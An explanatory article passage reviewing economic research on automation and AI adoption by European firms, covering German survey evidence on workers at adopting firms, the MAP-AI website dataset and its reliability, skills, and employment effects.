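The World Economic Forum published the first article, *A robot is coming for your job?*, in November 2016, a few months after the Europe study. In it, the team behind the 9 percent estimate again treated inequality and retraining as more pressing than mass unemployment, partly because of the net job gain in Europe. They also warned that the results might differ in emerging economies, which start with less technology.

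In their April 2018 essay, Arnold, Gregory and colleagues proposed that governments pay for training while people still have jobs, rather than wait until they are unemployed. They argued that employers' own courses would not be enough, because the workers most at risk are the least likely to see a need for training. Four-fifths of German workers felt they had to keep developing their skills, but the share was lower among the low-skilled. About a third of low-skilled workers said that digital technology had reduced the skills their jobs required.

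In the essay, Arnold and his co-authors also acknowledged that some people will not be able to meet rising demands however much training they get, and expected them to face greater risks of unemployment and low income. They called this a challenge for social policy but proposed no specific remedy, because there was too little research on how many people it would affect or what would help them.

Their third point, about tax, follows from the gap between the upper and lower bounds. They asked whether it makes sense to tax income from capital more lightly than income from work if wages support more local jobs than profits do. They suggested that rebalancing the two taxes might lead to more jobs from digital technology, but did not propose any rates.

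The bounds in the Europe study show that where profits go could matter a great deal for jobs, but the study can't show what taxing automation would do because its model contains no taxes. The job gains begin with cheaper machines, so a tax that made investment in them more expensive would reduce displacement but also weaken the price cuts that create new jobs. A tax on profits that left investment unchanged would avoid this problem, provided the government spent the revenue in Europe.

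## What has he found about firms that adopt AI and other new technologies?

Gregory and his co-authors found that workers who stayed in German firms that bought new technology did at least as well as workers in other firms. They also found that some firms, mostly large ones, contributed disproportionately to the decline in routine jobs. More recently, he and Julio Garbers found signs of AI on the websites of 12 percent of firms in four European countries in 2024, up from 1 percent in 2016.

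The 9 percent estimate was about what machines could do. These studies are about the technology that firms actually use.

### Workers in firms that bought new technology

In spring 2016, ZEW and the German employment agency's research institute, IAB, surveyed 2,032 German establishments by telephone. Managers divided their equipment into three levels and estimated the share of each in 2016 and, from memory, in 2011. The levels were manual technology, such as drilling machines and photocopiers; digital technology, such as computers and industrial robots; and frontier technology, such as cloud computing, big-data tools, AI and factories that largely run themselves. The survey doesn't give a separate share for AI.

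In *How Do Workers Adjust When Firms Adopt New Technologies?*, Genz, Gregory and colleagues (2021) linked the answers to social security records. For five years, they followed 172,714 people who worked in these firms in June 2011, including those who moved elsewhere. They classified each firm mainly by which level of technology had grown most as a share of its equipment. By this rule, 22 percent of German firms were frontier adopters, 49 percent digital adopters and 29 percent non-adopters.

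The table compares workers in adopting firms with similar workers in non-adopting firms over the five years:

| Outcome | Digital adopters | Frontier adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Days employed at the original firm | +63 | +21* |
| Wage growth of those who stayed | +2.3 points* | +2.7 points |
| Wage growth of those who changed firms | −8.1 points | −11.9 points |
| Total earnings of those who stayed | +8.8% | +5.5%* |

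An asterisk marks a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

 The 2.7-point gain in wage growth is itself only weakly significant.

Workers who left adopters still got higher wages, but their wages grew less than those of workers who left non-adopters. Genz and her co-authors found no sign that adoption led to more unemployment. Workers in IT occupations gained most: at frontier adopters they stayed 286 days longer and their wages grew 7 points more. They made up about 3 percent of the workforce, so they barely affect the averages. The wage gains were concentrated in service firms, which suggests that office technology helped workers more than production machinery did.

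The technology may not have caused these differences. Before any adjustment, workers at digital adopters stayed 135 days longer, but more than half of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the workers and firms. The adjustment doesn't include starting wages, which averaged €85 a day at digital adopters and €72 at non-adopters in 2011. Part of the gap in total earnings may therefore have existed before the investments.

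IZA's *What happens to workers at firms that adopt new technologies* gives two possible reasons for the weaker results at frontier adopters. The newest technologies may be less useful than people expected, or the firms may still have been adapting to them. The data end in 2016, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### Which firms cut routine jobs?

The share of routine jobs in German employment fell by about 2.4 percentage points between 2011 and 2016, according to IZA (2024). In *De-Routinization in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Arntz, Genz and colleagues (2024) used the same survey to find out which firms accounted for the decline. Their sample has 1,660 firms that existed throughout the period, with records for 318,316 employees.

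This time the researchers classified firms by the type of technology they had invested the most money in, using estimates of each firm's capital. Only 7.9 percent of firms counted as frontier adopters, compared with 22 percent in the 2021 study. This percentage depends heavily on the definition, because a firm that raised its frontier share from 1 to 5 percent while spending mostly on ordinary computers could count under the old rule but not the new one.

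The share of routine jobs fell most among frontier adopters as a group, yet the average frontier adopter did not reduce its share. These can both be true when firms differ in size. For example, if a firm with 900 workers cuts its routine share from 40 to 35 percent and a firm with 100 workers raises its share from 40 to 50 percent, the average change per firm is an increase of 2.5 percentage points. But the two firms' combined share falls from 40 to 36.5 percent, or 365 of their 1,000 workers.

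Large frontier adopters reduced their share of routine jobs, and their answers about skills and training suggest that they were better prepared to retrain staff. Frontier adopters that already had few routine jobs also grew faster, which lowers the share of routine jobs in the whole economy even if machines replace no workers.

In *Frontier Technology Adopters and the Aggregate Decline of Routine Jobs*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, Arntz, Genz and colleagues concluded that frontier technology does not replace routine work by itself, and that a firm's size and existing workforce matter. This finding is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that assigns the same job losses to every firm that buys a given technology.

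Gregory and five co-authors also studied how adoption can slow down in *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis*, which they circulated in 2024 and again in 2025. Firms invested less in frontier technology during the pandemic, according to the title of a related policy brief from October 2024.

### AI on three million websites

*The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* (Garbers and Gregory, 2026) uses company websites to study how AI spread after 2016 and how Germany compared with its neighbours, which the German survey could not show. Its dataset, MAP-AI, covers about three million firms in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg from 2016 to 2024.

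The website texts come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and average six pages per firm per year, with about 500 words per page. The researchers gave each page to Magistral, a language model from the French company Mistral, together with the year, the page's language and a definition of AI from a European Commission expert group. The model had to answer 1 if it could reasonably infer that the organisation "was involved with AI", and 0 otherwise, with a short explanation. The researchers also instructed it to ignore the tests that websites use to keep out bots.

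The model then classified firms with signs of AI by their roles and the types of AI they used, and a firm could have several of each. In 2024, 47 percent of these firms were adopters that used AI in their own operations or products, up from about 14 percent in 2016. That year, 41 percent developed AI applications and 3 percent developed the underlying technology. The most common named type was predictive and analytical AI, at 30 percent. The share using generative AI rose by 9 percentage points over the period.

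"Involved with AI" is broader than using it at work, since it also includes investing in AI start-ups and advising on AI as a consultant. If 47 percent of the 12 percent are adopters, they make up just under 6 percent of all firms in the data. This is a low estimate of use, because many developers presumably use AI too.

In *AI adoption by firms in Luxembourg and neighbouring countries*, Garbers, Gathmann and Gregory (2026) estimate that 23 percent of firms in Luxembourg used AI in 2024, compared with 16 percent in Germany, 10 percent in France and 8 percent in Belgium. Luxembourg's higher figure may partly reflect its many financial firms, which use AI more than most. Finance accounts for 31.5 percent of the Luxembourg firms, but only 5.9 percent of firms in the four countries together.

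To remove this effect, the researchers calculated what each country's rate would be if all four had the same mix of industries. Luxembourg's rate fell to 14.3 percent, slightly below Germany's 14.8 percent, while the French and Belgian rates hardly changed. Luxembourg's lead comes from its many financial firms.

### Exposure and adoption

Measuring adoption directly matters because an industry's exposure to AI can differ from its actual use of AI. Legal and accounting services score very high on an index of AI exposure by the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans, which estimates how far AI could affect the work in each industry. Yet Garbers and Gregory found that very few firms in these industries reported using AI. In IT services and computer manufacturing, adoption was higher than the exposure scores suggested.

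Regulation, missing skills or the way firms organise their work could explain such gaps. A law firm may also have good reasons not to mention AI, such as clients' concerns about confidentiality. Website data can't show whether a firm that doesn't mention AI uses it.

### How reliable is the 12 percent?

Two people checked the model's answers on a sample of 967 website texts. They agreed with all 480 answers that found no AI, but rejected 59 of the 487 that did. The precision, or the share of positive answers that were right, was therefore

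428 / 487 = 0.88

If the same share of flagged firms is right, the 12 percent falls to about 10.5 percent.

The correction could be larger, because the model classifies one page at a time. Suppose one flagged page is enough to flag a firm, and the model flags 1,000 pages, 880 correctly and 120 wrongly. If the 880 pages belong to 220 firms with four AI pages each, and the 120 errors fall on 120 other firms, then 120 of the 340 flagged firms are flagged wrongly. The 12 percent would then shrink to just under 8 percent.

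The checkers also saw the model's answer and reasoning before giving their own verdict, which makes agreement more likely. Garbers and Gregory ran two further tests for firms the model might have missed. It recognised 384 of 385 firms with web addresses ending in ".ai", and 525 of 528 known AI start-ups. These are easy cases, so the results are little guide to how well the model recognises less obvious ones, such as a builder who mentions a planning tool once.

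Errors can also add up, because a firm that the model has flagged once stays flagged as long as its website is active. If the model wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the remaining firms each year, over 4 percent would carry a false flag after nine years, even if no firm had adopted AI. The researchers chose this rule because they think firms rarely give up AI and because the archive holds different pages from year to year. Both reasons are sensible, but part of the rise from 1 to 12 percent could be an artefact of the rule.

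Firms may also exaggerate their use of AI on their websites to impress customers. Garbers and Gregory reply that websites usually describe technology that firms use, and that exaggerated claims would make their data match other sources less closely. They compared their adoption rates by industry with those from a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and found a correlation of 0.94.

This is good evidence that the data rank industries correctly, but not that the rates themselves are accurate. If the website data showed twice the true rate in every industry, the correlation would be the same. The researchers also argue that firms don't systematically exaggerate, because industries lie both above and below the fitted line. However, a fitted line normally has points on both sides, whether or not firms exaggerate.

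The ranking of countries is less certain. In MAP-AI, Belgium comes last, behind France. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) instead found fairly high adoption in the Benelux countries and much lower adoption in France, using surveys of workers and firms, including the Eurostat survey.

The 12 percent also applies only to firms with usable websites, about a fifth of the 15.7 million firms in the business database the researchers used. On the other hand, websites don't show when employees use a chatbot unless their firm advertises it. In early 2026, 32 percent of workers in the six European countries that Bick and his co-authors surveyed used generative AI for their jobs. MAP-AI is therefore better for comparing industries than for establishing how many firms use AI.

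### Skills and adoption

Firms whose employees have data and AI skills are more likely to show signs of AI. To measure skills, Garbers and Gregory matched LinkedIn profiles to about 1.3 million firms. They then used a statistical method to narrow 2,709 skills to about 600 by dropping those that added little to the prediction. About 40 percent of the remaining skills were data skills, such as SQL, a language for querying databases. Only 3 percent were AI skills, but these were the strongest predictors on average, and machine learning was by far the strongest of them.

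In their policy brief, Garbers and colleagues conclude that "skills policy is AI policy" and recommend training in data and machine learning, especially in industries that lag behind, as well as more advice and shared computing facilities for smaller firms. The slogan is stronger than the evidence for training. Firms may hire machine learning specialists because they have already decided to use AI, and firms that sell AI products need such people anyway. LinkedIn also doesn't show when someone learned a skill, so a programmer who learned Python in 2020 counts as having known it in 2016.

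The skill categories come from *Skill Demand in the Age of AI*, an unpublished 2025 manuscript by Gregory and three co-authors. It separates AI, data and prediction skills from human skills such as judgement and leadership. The reasoning is that AI makes predictions cheaper, so people who can decide what to do with them may become more valuable. For example, a bank may need fewer people to estimate loan risk but still need someone to decide which risks to accept.

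Gregory has also measured technology skills across the whole German labour market. Genz, Gregory and Lehmer (2026), in *AI-Powered Skill Classification*, took the skills for each occupation from an expert database of the German employment agency. They used generative AI to write a standard description of each skill, and a second, trained model to sort the skills into manual, digital and frontier. In 2023, the average worker's skills were 42 percent manual, 38 percent digital and 20 percent frontier.

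Between 2012 and 2023, occupations shifted towards frontier skills. Employment growth tended to be weakest in occupations with a middling change in these skills, and stronger in those with a smaller or larger change. This pattern doesn't show that the skills caused the growth, and a database of job requirements can't show how much time people spend using AI at work.

### Does AI adoption cost jobs?

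MAP-AI measures AI adoption, not its effect on jobs. In their introduction, Garbers and Gregory call the economic effect unclear, citing one study that found hardly any significant effect on employment and another that found early signs of job losses.

In *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of AI adoption in Europe, using data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. They estimated that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4 percent, and found no adverse effect on employment in the firms that adopt it. The productivity gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms.

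Successful firms may be more likely to buy AI, so simply comparing firms that use it with firms that don't would be misleading. The researchers therefore predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms, which the European firm's success should not influence. The method can still fail if something, such as a worldwide boom in an industry, affects firms in both places.

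Firms that adopt AI could also keep their staff by taking customers from competitors, who then cut jobs. Data on whole industries cover both groups of firms. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between an industry's AI adoption and its employment in Europe or the United States. In European industries with 10 percentage points more adoption, productivity grew 2 to 5 percentage points more over periods ending in 2024, although the researchers stress that AI may not be the cause.

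Neither study rules out later job losses. According to Bick and his co-authors, AI adoption by European firms has more than doubled since 2023, so more than half of the firms that now use AI have started since then.
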